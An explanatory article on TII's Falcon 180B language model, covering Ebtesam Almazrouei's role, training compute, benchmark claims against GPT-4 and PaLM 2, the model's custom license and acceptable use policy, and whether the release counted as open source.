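# Ebtesam Almazrouei, Falcon 180B and Its Custom License

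## What TII released in September 2023, and Almazrouei's part in it

Falcon 180B is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released it on 6 September 2023. Anyone who accepted TII's terms could download the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and run it on their own hardware. On the day of the launch, Sharma noted in *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development* that Google and OpenAI kept their main models closed, citing the danger that people would use them to spread misinformation.

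TII opened in 2020 and belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Falcon 180B was the largest of three models in a series. The smaller two, Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B, came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. TII released Falcon 180B under its own license, which allows commercial use but adds restrictions. It also offered a chat version, trained further to follow instructions. At release, the download page on Hugging Face, *falcon-180B*, had the note "Paper coming soon", and the technical paper came out later that year.

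### Almazrouei's role and later posts

The launch statement from the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) lists Ebtesam Almazrouei as executive director and acting chief researcher of TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, which works on large language models. The best evidence of how much of Falcon was her work is the list of who did what in the project's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), since her titles don't settle that.

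The paper's list of contributions has three people under leadership: Julien Launay, Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah. Almazrouei is also one of five people listed for writing the paper. Baptiste Pannier, Launay and Daniel Hesslow handled the main training run, Pannier and Hesslow built the software for it, and Guilherme Penedo is listed first of five people under web data. Of the three leaders, only Launay also appears under the technical headings. The paper's authors are listed alphabetically, so the citation "Almazrouei et al." does not indicate that she was its main author.

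Later biographies give her more credit. *Connecting the world and beyond* (2024), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, refers to "her pioneering Falcon AI models", and *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*, a profile on the site of the software company H2O.ai, also says she "pioneered" them. That is fair if it means she helped lead the project. The contributions list may even understate her share, because such lists record little of what leaders do, such as winning a budget or hiring, but it doesn't support the idea that she designed or trained the model herself.

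Since TII, Almazrouei has worked for the UN, her own company and the Abu Dhabi government. In May 2024 she became chairperson of the AI for Good Impact Initiative, an ITU programme that applies AI to the UN's development goals, according to Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global AI ecosystems* (2024). By October 2024 she had founded a company, AIE3, and was a senior consultant to the ITU. In October 2025 she joined Kazakhstan's council on AI, which the country's president chairs, according to DIPMF's *Speakers of the 11th Edition*. By then she was running the Office of AI & Advanced Technology at the Abu Dhabi Department of Finance, according to Emirates 24/7's *Kazakhstan Appoints Emirati AI Expert to Presidential Council*. She was the department's executive director for technology advisory as of 18 November 2026, according to the most recent account, Emarat Al Youm's *«أول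 إماراتية» رائدة في الذكاء الاصطناعي توجّه رسالة لبنات الوطن* (2026). She still chaired the AI for Good initiative and sat on the Kazakh council, and she was a trustee of the American University of Sharjah.

### What is in the download

The "180B" in the name stands for 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its vocabulary has 65,024 tokens, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The model takes in up to 2,048 tokens at a time, passes them through 80 layers of arithmetic that use the parameters, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

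Pretraining gives the parameters useful values. The training software feeds the model real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. The final values are the weights, which TII put online. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without going back to TII.

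TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens this way. Most came from RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that TII had filtered and cleared of duplicates, and Almazrouei and colleagues chose not to show the model any of the text twice. Pretraining only teaches a model to continue text, so the base version had no training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. TII advised users to add guardrails, meaning checks against harmful output, before building a product on it.

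### The cost of training it

TII rented up to 4,096 A100s, Nvidia chips made for AI work, from Amazon's cloud. At that scale, a day of training equals more than 11 years on one chip, and faulty chips became a routine problem. Almazrouei and colleagues traced most of the hardware failures to corrupted memory, and had the software run test multiplications each time it started to catch bad chips.

They put the total training compute at 43,500 petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. So the total is:

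43,500 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

A common rule of thumb gives a way to check this. In training, each parameter costs about six operations per token: two when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and about four when the software works out the correction. Multiplying by the parameters and the tokens gives:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

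The two agree to within one percent, but this is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since the team may well have used the same rule to get its figure. The chip-hours provide a separate check. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) reports that the run took about 7 million chip-hours, which is 71 days if all 4,096 chips ran without a break. Each chip would then have averaged about 150 trillion operations a second, which is a bit under half of the A100's rated maximum and believable for a run this large.

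TII also advertised that Falcon 180B was trained with four times the compute of Llama 2, the open-weight model that Meta had released that summer. This is about right. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Falcon 180B used about 4.5 times as many.

### The cost of running it

TII published the weights in a format that takes two bytes per parameter, so the weights of the 180-billion-parameter model alone take up 360 GB. An 80 GB A100, the larger version of the chip, holds less than a quarter of that. The model card on Hugging Face lists a minimum of 400 GB of memory, with eight 80 GB chips (640 GB) as a suggested setup. The memory left over holds intermediate results for the text being processed. Falcon 7B, by contrast, runs on an Apple M2, a chip for consumer computers. Anyone could download Falcon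 180B, but running it at full precision required a server that few individuals owned.

Changing the model takes more memory than running it. During training, the software keeps a correction for each parameter, a more precise copy of it and several running averages. This takes 20 bytes per parameter, compared with two for running the model. Almazrouei and colleagues calculate a total of 3,600 GB for Falcon 180B, which would fill 90 of the 40 GB chips they trained on. They reduced this to 765 GB by splitting the extra data across machines. Anyone retraining all the parameters by the same method would have the same memory requirements.

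The Falcon team concedes that it could have made a model that was cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer. Falcon 180B was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for the largest Llama 2. A developer pays for longer training once, but users pay for extra parameters every time the model runs. When the team started, it did not know how much usable web text it would have, which led it towards a bigger model and a shorter run. It recommends training future large models on 10 to 15 trillion tokens.

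### Did it rank just behind GPT-4?

At the launch, the Technology Innovation Institute said Falcon 180B had gone to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for pretrained open models. It also said the model was on par with PaLM 2 Large, the model behind Google's chatbot Bard, and, compared with closed models, ranked "just behind" GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

The leaderboard claim is accurate, but the margin was small. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023) gives scores of 68.74 for Falcon 180B and 67.35 for Llama 2, a difference of about 1.4 points. Falcon 180B used 4.5 times as much compute as Llama 2.

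The evidence for the PaLM 2 claim is decent but comes from one set of tests. Almazrouei and colleagues ran Falcon 180B on most of a group of language tasks that Google had used for PaLM 2, with a set-up close to Google's. Falcon averaged 77.1, which is 99.5% of PaLM 2 Large's 77.5. Falcon was ahead on commonsense tests and on recall of facts. It was well behind on ANLI, where a model has to judge whether a statement follows from a passage (60.5 against 73.1 in the first of three rounds), and on the reading test RACE (56.7 against 62.3). The researchers suspect that the wording of the prompts explains part of the RACE gap. TII's claim that Falcon did this at half the size rests on a press report, since Google had not published PaLM 2's parameter count.

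The launch statement overstated Falcon 180B's performance relative to GPT-4. The paper compares the two models on four tests. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and Winogrande tests whether it can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. The last column gives the share of the gap between GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, and GPT-4 that Falcon 180B closes.

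| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 36% |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 | 23% |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 4% |

The launch statement's "just behind" is accurate for Winogrande. On MMLU, the broadest of the four tests in the table, Falcon 180B is level with GPT-3.5 and almost 16 points short of GPT-4. The largest Llama 2 scores 68.9 on MMLU with well under half the parameters. Almazrouei and colleagues attribute the weak result to their training text, which was heavy on web pages and light on technical sources. Falcon 180B also trails on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. It solved 35.4%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, after training on text that was only 3% code. The paper describes the model's results on the four tests as "between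 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4", which is more accurate than the launch statement but still slightly overstates the MMLU result.

TII's claim may still be true purely as a ranking, if no other closed model fell in between. The paper can't establish that either, because it includes no scores for Claude, a system from the American company Anthropic that it mentions as widely used.

All these scores are also less precise than the decimals suggest, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the rival models' scores come from their developers' own papers, which seldom give the exact prompts. On ARC, GPT-4 was given 25 worked examples before each question and Falcon only two, which if anything probably held Falcon back. Listing the possible answers in the prompt raised Falcon 180B's score from 63.7 to 83.5 on ARC Challenge, and from 47.6 to 76.4 on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The paper compares that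 76.4 with 60.2 for Meta's largest Llama 2 model. Falcon would have scored lower than Llama 2 without the listed answers, so whether its lead is real depends on how Meta wrote its prompts.

The comparison that the Falcon paper calls its fairest used identical prompts and scoring throughout. It included only GPT-3 and other older or smaller models, so it doesn't show how Falcon 180B compares with GPT-4 or PaLM 2.

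## What the license allows and forbids

The Falcon 180B license was the third set of terms TII had applied to a large Falcon model in under four months. The first covered Falcon 40B, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced in May 2023 as "open source for research and commercial use". TII promised in a press release, which ITWeb Africa (2023) carried, that the license would be "built upon the principles of open-source Apache 2.0 software". But under the TII Falcon LLM License (2023), anyone who expected to earn revenue directly from the model had to apply to TII for permission and pay a royalty, 10% by default, on any revenue from it above $1 million a year. At that rate, a company earning $3 million a year from Falcon 40B would have paid $200,000.

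This lasted about a week. On 31 May TII moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0 and dropped the royalties, citing "global demand for inclusive access to AI" in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023). When Falcon 180B came out under different terms, a Hugging Face user asked in the thread *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* whether the Apache license should have carried over. Another user correctly answered that it didn't have to. TII owns both models and can license each as it likes, although it can't revoke the Apache license it has already granted for Falcon 40B.

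The Falcon 180B TII License, which TII publishes on its *Terms and Conditions* page (2024), is based on the text of Apache 2.0. It has no general royalty, but it adds a list of forbidden purposes and limits offering the model to others as a service.

### The grant

Section 2 gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, irrevocable" copyright license to copy, modify and share the model. Section 3 adds a license to any patents the model would otherwise infringe. Both are free of charge, including for businesses, except for what the license calls Hosting Use.

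The license is "irrevocable", so TII can't withdraw permission just because it has changed its mind. But the grant is "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", so it only covers people who follow the terms, and those include a policy that TII can rewrite. The only termination clause is about patents. A user who sues anyone, claiming that Falcon 180B infringes a patent, loses the patent license on the day the suit is filed.

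TII also dropped a restriction from the May license, which had counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work. A developer who used Falcon 40B to write training text for a new model would have had to follow TII's terms for that model too. Under the 180B license, such models are probably exempt from the credit line and the hosting limits. Section 5.2 still bars anyone from using the model's output to create something for a purpose the policy forbids.

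### Passing the terms on

Under section 4, people who share the model or a derivative work must put the acceptable use rules and the hosting limits into their agreement with the recipient. They must also include a copy of the license and mark the files they changed. Recipients who share it again have the same duties, so in theory the restrictions apply to every later copy of the weights.

Section 6 requires any public statement about a derivative work to say prominently that the work "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". Users can ask TII for different wording, and TII agrees not to refuse unreasonably.

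Clause 4.1(b) mistakenly refers to the hosting limits "as set out in Section 8", which is about trademarks. The hosting limits are in section 9. The mistake appears in both TII's own copy and a copy reposted on Hugging Face. It probably comes from the May license, where section 8 covered commercial use. TII replaced that section with the one on hosting and added a section on acceptable use before it, so the hosting section became number 9. The mistake is unlikely to help anyone escape the hosting limits, because the definitions at the start of the license refer to section 9 and nothing in section 8 concerns hosting.

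### The acceptable use policy

Section 5 makes users follow a separate policy "at all times", and makes them responsible for anyone who uses the model on their behalf. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is short. It forbids using Falcon 180B or a derivative work:

1. in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation, from local to international;
2. to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings in any way", or to try to;
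3. to generate or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others";
4. to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

The policy doesn't mention weapons, surveillance, hacking or medical advice, so it covers them only where they break a law or fit one of the other three rules. Some of its wording is too broad to take literally. The ban on harming living beings would include insects, so a pest-control company that used the model to plan its work would be in breach, and the ban on disparaging others could cover a harsh restaurant review.

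TII recommended guardrails, and on the model's Hugging Face page it lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. But neither the license nor the policy requires guardrails or such an assessment, so a company could release a chatbot with no safety training or filters and still comply if it followed the four rules.

### Hosting Use

Section 9 defines Hosting Use as offering third parties "shared instances or managed services" based on Falcon 180B, or on a fine-tuned version of it, through an inference API or a fine-tuning API. An inference API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines and get the output back. A fine-tuning API lets the customer train their own version of the model. Applications that use the model in the background don't count as Hosting Use.

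The Falcon 180B license does not permit Hosting Use. A company that wants permission must write to TII. If TII agrees, the two sign a separate license, for which TII can charge. The Falcon 180B license sets no price, deadline or criteria for approval.

Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) describes the clause as aimed at cloud providers, a narrow but crucial group, and as likely to have little effect on researchers and amateurs who host the model themselves. It correctly identifies who needs permission, but few individuals had a server that could run Falcon 180B, so many small users would have needed someone else's API. If few providers obtained permission, those users had fewer ways to try the model.

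### How the terms apply in practice

TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* settles the most common business cases. Other cases depend on how one reads the license, and a court might read it differently.

A hospital can run Falcon 180B on rented servers, because the FAQ allows internal tools on the user's own or leased infrastructure. The hospital must follow patient-privacy law when it uses the model, since breaking the law would also break the policy.

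A company can sell a chatbot built on the model without paying TII, as the FAQ confirms. If it has fine-tuned the model, it must include the credit line in public statements about that version. The license is less clear about whether the company has to hold its customers to the acceptable use policy. The duty to pass on the rules seems to apply to copies of the model that a company distributes, and a chatbot's customers don't receive a copy. For non-commercial users, the May license counted giving third parties access "via any means" as distribution, but the 180B license has no equivalent.

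Selling API access to a fine-tuned version requires a separate license from TII. The FAQ mentions only providers "monetizing" access, but the license covers anyone who offers it, so a university that let outsiders use its API for free would probably need permission too. A company offering an API to its own subsidiaries would not, because the license treats organizations under common control as a single user. The Hugging Face page gives the commands for starting an API server, but whether running one is Hosting Use depends on who can send it requests.

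A cloud provider can lease a dedicated instance, a copy of the model that serves one customer. According to the FAQ, the license "only restricts the provisioning of shared instances". But the license text also mentions "managed services", which could include a dedicated copy that the provider runs for the customer through an API. The FAQ supports the provider but refers readers to the full license, so a cautious provider would get TII's agreement in writing.

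Section 4 clearly allows someone who fine-tunes the model to post the new weights online if they follow the rules on passing the terms on, though the FAQ doesn't cover this. It is less certain whether they can add their own license terms. Clause 4.2 in the reposted copy lets them do so for their modifications, but TII's own page omits that clause. The omission may be an accident, since TII included the same clause in its later licenses.

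The policy is weak on false stories that people spread for money. Suppose a website uses Falcon 180B to invent celebrity news to attract advertising. The stories are verifiably false, but the rule on false information doesn't apply because the site's purpose is profit. TII would have to show that the site broke a law, such as one on fraud, or defamed or harassed someone. An invented story that flatters its subject might not break any rule.

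The policy is hardest to apply to military use, which it doesn't name. An army could use the model to translate documents or schedule repairs. Read literally, though, the policy forbids using it to choose targets, even for attacks that are lawful under the laws of war, because their purpose is to harm people and the ban on harming living beings has no exception for lawful harm. The same literal reading also forbids pest control, so a court might look for a narrower meaning, but the policy offers little guidance on what that would be.

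### Can TII change the rules later?

The license defines the acceptable use policy as whatever version is currently on TII's website. Section 5.3 lets TII update the policy "from time to time" and makes users responsible for checking. TII doesn't have to give notice, and existing users have no right to stay on the old version.

Hugging Face users objected to this soon after the release. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 asked whether TII could effectively cancel a license by changing the policy. A commenter in the same thread suggested that TII might bring back royalties once people were comfortable with the model. In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a user argued that the license was worse than Falcon 40B's original one because TII could shut down a successful business by adding one line to the policy.

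The objection is largely right. A new rule against using Falcon 180B for financial advice, for example, would fit the policy's form, and a company that had built its product on that use would have to stop or be in breach. Under the royalty license, a company at least agreed a rate with TII in advance. The worry about royalties is weaker, since section 2 makes the license "royalty free and without charge" and a fee in the policy would contradict it. A court might also refuse to enforce a change that made the irrevocable grant worthless, but a small company would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

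Neither thread contains a reply from TII, and there is no sign that TII has ever used the power. The policy on its website is still dated September 2023 and has the same four rules as a copy posted on Hugging Face. About 11 months after TII added the policy to its *falcon-180b-license* repository, the file list showed no edits to it since.

### What TII can do about a breach

BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOM language model, wrote in its license that it added use restrictions so the licensor could enforce them against misuse (text reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB). For TII, enforcement would mean asking the user to stop and then going to court.

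TII could argue that the user had infringed its copyright by going beyond the license, or had broken a contract. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program produces them rather than a person. The contract argument is strongest against people who downloaded the model from TII's Hugging Face page, where they had to accept the license and policy first. It is weaker against someone who got a copy from a stranger who didn't pass on the terms, as the license requires. The license also doesn't specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear the case.

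Even a court victory would not let TII recall the weights. They are files on the user's disks, and the model runs without contacting TII, so TII cannot switch it off. Taking down TII's download page would only stop new downloads from there. A court could order someone to delete their copies if TII knew who had them and the court had jurisdiction over that person. TII has far more control over its Falcon mobile app. Under the app's terms of November 2025, which are on the same page as the model licenses, TII can suspend a user's access without notice, and disputes go to the courts of the United Arab Emirates.

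TII would also have to find out about the breach. This is easy for Hosting Use, because a company selling API access has to advertise it. But a person who generates harassing messages on a private server leaves no record with TII. The license therefore protects TII's commercial interests better than it prevents harm, whatever TII intended. TII's license and policy don't describe how TII would look for misuse or handle reports of it. This was common at the time. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

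### The licenses for later models

TII dropped the hosting limits from its next license, for Falcon 2 in May 2024, and has left them out of the later licenses on its terms page, but it kept nearly all the other conditions.

| License | Date | Royalty | Use policy | Hosting limits | Credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon LLM License (first license for Falcon 40B) | May 2023 | 10% above $1 million a year, by default | No | No | Yes |
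| Apache 2.0 (Falcon 40B) | From 31 May 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Falcon 180B TII License | September 2023 | No, except under a separate hosting license | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon 2 11B TII License | May 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falcon Mamba 7B TII License | August 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| TII Falcon License (Falcon 3) | December 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The same four rules apply to Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 as to Falcon 180B. Users still have to pass them on, and TII can still change them, so Hugging Face's objection applies to the later models too. TII can attach the December 2024 license to any model, and the credit line in that license refers to "artificial intelligence technology" instead of the "Falcon LLM technology" in earlier licenses. TII has not extended the looser terms to Falcon 180B, whose license on the same page still limits hosting.

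TII's later models don't all have the same terms. The Falcon-H1 language models of 2025 came out under the TII Falcon License, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*, although the model card for *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* gives the name as "Falcon-LLM License". *Falcon Perception*, a small 2026 model that finds objects in images, is under Apache 2.0, with no use policy. In October 2026 TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a language model for the Emirati dialect. Al Bayan (2026) reported that it would be available through TII's Falcon Chat platform, but mentioned no license for the weights.

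TII's website makes these differences unclear. Its *Falcon Models* page describes the Falcon 40B download as subject to TII's terms and acceptable use policy, even though TII moved that model to Apache 2.0 in 2023.

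## Whether Falcon 180B counted as open

Falcon 180B was an open-weight model but not an open-source one. "Open weights" means only that the weights can be downloaded, and anyone who accepted TII's terms could download them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the model as open-weight. "Open source" is a stricter term from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. TII called the model "open access", a term with no settled meaning for AI models. Open Future found the term confusing because it normally refers to academic publishing.

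The label can matter legally because the EU's AI Act applies lighter rules to models that count as open, as Gibney (2024) noted in *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*.

### TII's conflicting labels

At the launch, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) described Falcon 40B as "open source" and Falcon 180B as "open access", which matched their licenses. The Falcon 180B license begins with a warning that it is "different to other 'open access' licenses". Some of the press missed the distinction. Arab News reported in *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI* (2023) that TII would offer the model as open source. The Decoder put "open-source" in its headline but warned that commercial use was "very restrictive". That is too strong, since most businesses could use the model for free.

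TII's researchers then blurred the distinction themselves. In their paper's conclusion, Almazrouei and colleagues call Falcon 180B "the best open-source model currently available" and then list what TII has released "under permissive open-source licenses". The first item on that list puts Falcon 180B under "a dedicated responsible AI use license". A license that restricts use is not open source in the usual sense, so the two descriptions conflict. This looks more like careless drafting than an attempt to mislead, since a table near the start of the paper also gives the separate license.

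TII has kept using "open source" loosely. On its website, it describes Falcon Mamba 7B as "open source" and Falcon 3 as part of an "open-source" series, although both models' licenses include an acceptable use policy. Other developers do the same. Liesenfeld (2025), who helps run an index of how open AI models are, accused the French company Mistral of "open-washing" for treating open weights as open source. *Open source AI discovery*, a 2025 study of model licenses, found that custom licenses with usage restrictions were becoming more common, especially for developers' flagship models.

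### Did it meet the open source definitions?

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Falcon 180B fails at least three of the definition's ten criteria.

An open source license must not restrict use in any "field of endeavor". TII's license restricts one such field by requiring permission to host the model for customers as a business. TII's policy also forbids harassment, though that is arguably not a field of endeavor. Everyone who receives the program must also get the rights attached to it without needing a further license, but a hosting company needs one from TII. Even the policy's mildest rule, against breaking the law, may conflict with the definition, because the Initiative's notes let a license remind users of export laws but not make obeying them a condition.

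The definition also requires source code. TII's license classifies training datasets and software code as "Source" and a trained model as "Object" form, the category for compiled programs. It describes the initial release of Falcon 180B as "in Object form only", so the release contained no source by TII's own definitions.

TII could have replied that a definition written for software didn't fit an AI model, and in 2023 there was no agreed definition for AI. The Open Source Initiative published one in October 2024, 13 months after Falcon 180B's release, but the model would not have met that definition either.

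| Requirement | What TII released | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose without asking permission | Four forbidden uses, and hosting only with permission | No |
| Weights on open-source terms | All the weights, on TII's terms | No |
| A full account of the training data | A description of the sources and filtering, and a 600-billion-token extract | Partly |
| Complete code for processing the data and training the model | A description of the methods, with some pseudocode | No |

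The 2024 definition requires a developer to describe its training data in enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get any data that is available. It doesn't require the developer to publish all the data. TII's extract is 12% of the 5 trillion tokens in RefinedWeb, and its account of the rest is uneven. The model card on Hugging Face lists sizes for six sources of text that total 1,000 billion tokens, but TII trained Falcon 180B on 3,500 billion. TII trained Falcon 40B on 1,000 billion, so it probably copied the table from that model's card. The table also gives no source for its 60 billion tokens of books. The paper describes in much more detail how TII filtered the web pages.

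TII wrote its own training software, Gigatron. Almazrouei and colleagues explain how it works in some depth, which would help another team build something similar, but they don't list the code among TII's releases.

The Open Source Initiative was more generous. In 2024, its volunteers tested drafts of its open-source AI definition on 13 AI systems. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Falcon among the models that "would probably pass" with different legal terms, but notes that none of the results are certifications. It doesn't specify which Falcon model. Falcon 40B already had an open-source license, so the comment better fits Falcon 180B or Falcon 2, which came out in the same month as most of the reviews.

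This is weak evidence, because two volunteers reviewed Falcon without help from TII. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, reviewers who had no help from a system's developer struggled to find the documents they needed and left many entries blank. In the discussion below that report, the organizers decided that Mistral's Mixtral model failed because Mistral had not released its data-processing code under an approved license. Falcon 180B seems to fail for the same reason, so a new license alone probably wouldn't have made it open source.

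### The case for and against the hosting limit

In October 2023, Alek Tarkowski of the European think tank Open Future published the most detailed critique of the release. He called Meta's Llama 2 "a prime case of openwashing" and argued that Falcon followed a similar pattern, combining talk of open source with a license that broke the standard. He thought this was potentially dangerous because it diluted the meaning of "open source." The comparison was slightly harsh at the time, since Meta called Llama 2 open source but TII's launch statement didn't use the term for Falcon 180B. TII's paper, published about a month later, would have been better evidence for his argument.

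Tarkowski judged the license's two kinds of restriction separately. He called limits on behavior, such as those in TII's acceptable use policy, "a vital licensing innovation" that addresses some AI risks, though he acknowledged that some open-source advocates reject them. His argument supports such limits in general better than it supports TII's policy, which has four loosely worded rules and no stated means of enforcement.

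He was more critical of the hosting limit, which he called anti-competitive. Most organizations can't run a large model themselves, so they depend on a few cloud companies. *Open (For Business)*, a paper he cited on the politics of open AI, argues that sharing code therefore doesn't democratize the technology and mostly brings those companies new customers. But this also gives TII a reason for the limit, because if cloud companies profit most from free models, it seems fair to make them negotiate.

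The best argument for the limit is that Abu Dhabi's government funded the training, and without the clause any cloud company could have sold access to the model and kept all the revenue. TII left other uses free and reserved the right to charge only companies that resold the model more or less unchanged.

Hugging Face tried something similar in July 2023, with a custom license for text-generation-inference, the program that TII recommended for running Falcon 180B. The company wanted to stop firms with "bigger means" from hosting exact copies of its paid services. By April 2024 it considered this a failure. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), it said that the license had brought in no extra business by itself and that the legal uncertainty had made it harder for outsiders to contribute.

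TII's clause also affected projects that were no commercial threat. Petals is a non-commercial research project that lets people run large models from a laptop. Its developers wanted to add Falcon 180B but worried that their free API might count as Hosting Use. The license required them to email TII for permission, and they titled their Hugging Face post *The email from the license seems unreachable*. The clause had a reasonable aim but was too broad. TII could have limited it to companies above a certain revenue, as it had done with the royalty in its first Falcon license.

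### Did the license protect Amazon?

TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which then offered the model to its customers. Tarkowski thought AWS didn't seem bound by the hosting limit, and suggested that the license could be seen as protecting AWS's relationship with TII. He acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership.

Amazon probably didn't need an exception. According to AWS's *Falcon 180B foundation model from TII is now available via Amazon SageMaker*, customers deploy the model to "dedicated SageMaker instances". AWS starts a server with a copy of the model inside the customer's private network, and the customer pays until they delete it. TII explicitly allows this in its FAQ. AWS also offered the model under the ordinary Falcon 180B license and acceptable use policy. Google or Microsoft could have rented out dedicated copies in the same way.

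The license's wording on "managed services" still leaves some doubt. TahawulTech describes SageMaker as "a fully managed service", and SageMaker customers send requests to the model through an API. On a strict reading, Amazon would have needed permission, which TII could have given privately. But TII wrote both the license and the FAQ, so the FAQ is good evidence of how it meant the clause to work.

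Tarkowski has a better argument about the clause's effect. With a shared API, many customers split the cost of a server and each pays only for the text they process. A customer with a dedicated copy has to rent the whole machine, even when it sits idle. Rapidevelopers' *Falcon 180B API Rate Limits, Pricing & Performance (July 2026)*, a software company's guide, estimates the rent at about $32 an hour on AWS, or $23,000 a month. By ruling out shared access without permission, TII pushed users towards renting large servers. That helped Amazon, but would have helped any cloud company with the right chips.

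### The debate in autumn 2023

That autumn, governments and researchers were arguing about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. The White House issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the UK held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Between the two, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an open letter in favor of openness. Its signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm.

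Falcon 180B would have been a good example for either side. It had topped Hugging Face's leaderboard, and the base version had no training to refuse harmful requests. It also came from a public institute, which suited the argument that openness could reduce the power of a few large companies. Yet safety researchers, advocates of open models and major newspapers seem to have said little about Falcon 180B in particular. *Responsible Use* (2023), which the American think tank New America published days after the summit, discusses the risks and benefits of open models entirely through Meta's Llama. Tarkowski wrote about Falcon's license and the power of cloud companies, but not about whether the model was dangerous.

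The most likely reason is that Llama 2 made a better example. It came from a much better-known company, its smaller versions ran on far cheaper hardware, and Falcon 180B scored only slightly higher than the largest Llama 2 model on the leaderboard. Almost all the concerns people could raise about Falcon's open weights already applied to Llama 2.

### Openness ratings

The chat version of Falcon 180B scored 3.5 out of 14 in Opening Up ChatGPT, a table that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld launched in July 2023. The table rates models trained to follow instructions on each of 14 criteria, with one point for open, half a point for partly open and nothing for closed. Falcon was partly open on seven criteria and fully open on none. The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) run, grew out of this table.

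| Model | Score out of 14 |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 12.5 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 4.5 |
| Falcon 180B Chat | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.5 |

The scores are useful for comparing how much developers disclose, but less useful for comparing what users can do with a model. The criteria all count equally, so a developer loses as much for not having a peer-reviewed paper as for keeping the weights secret. Falcon 180B scores only three points above ChatGPT, although users could download and alter Falcon but not ChatGPT. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, scores much higher because Ai2 also released its data and code.

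The European Open Source AI Index no longer rates Falcon 180B. Its *Falcon* entry covers Falcon-H1, TII's 2025 model. The reviewers found only a small sample of the training data and no training code, and judged the license "not an open license". All three criticisms also apply to Falcon 180B.

### Did the license or the size limit its use?

There is little direct evidence of how many people used Falcon 180B. The figure of "over 12 million developers" in TII's launch statement is for the first Falcon release. In August 2026 the model's Hugging Face page showed 60 downloads in the previous month, but by then the model was long out of date. Epoch AI ranks it 213th of the 248 models it tracks, compared with 6th of 23 at its release.

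Rapidevelopers reports that no major provider offered Falcon 180B through a shared API in July 2026, and blames the license. The clause may well have kept providers away in 2023, when demand would have been highest, but by 2026 they had little reason to host such an old model under any license.

The evidence that Falcon 180B's size limited its use is clearer. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models are easier for others to build on. At launch, AWS could offer Falcon 180B in only two of its regions, both in the US, because the default setup needed a type of server that AWS didn't have elsewhere. Customers could run a compressed version on a server with less memory, but that version took about five times as long to produce each token.

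The two problems also made each other worse. In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, one user considered the model useless for anything but hobby projects and "too resource hungry" for those. It is hard to tell which problem mattered more, because Falcon 40B and Falcon 2 were both free of the hosting limit and much smaller. Falcon 40B was less than a quarter of the size, and Falcon 2, for which TII dropped the limit, had only 11 billion parameters.

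## What Almazrouei said about openness, capability and safety

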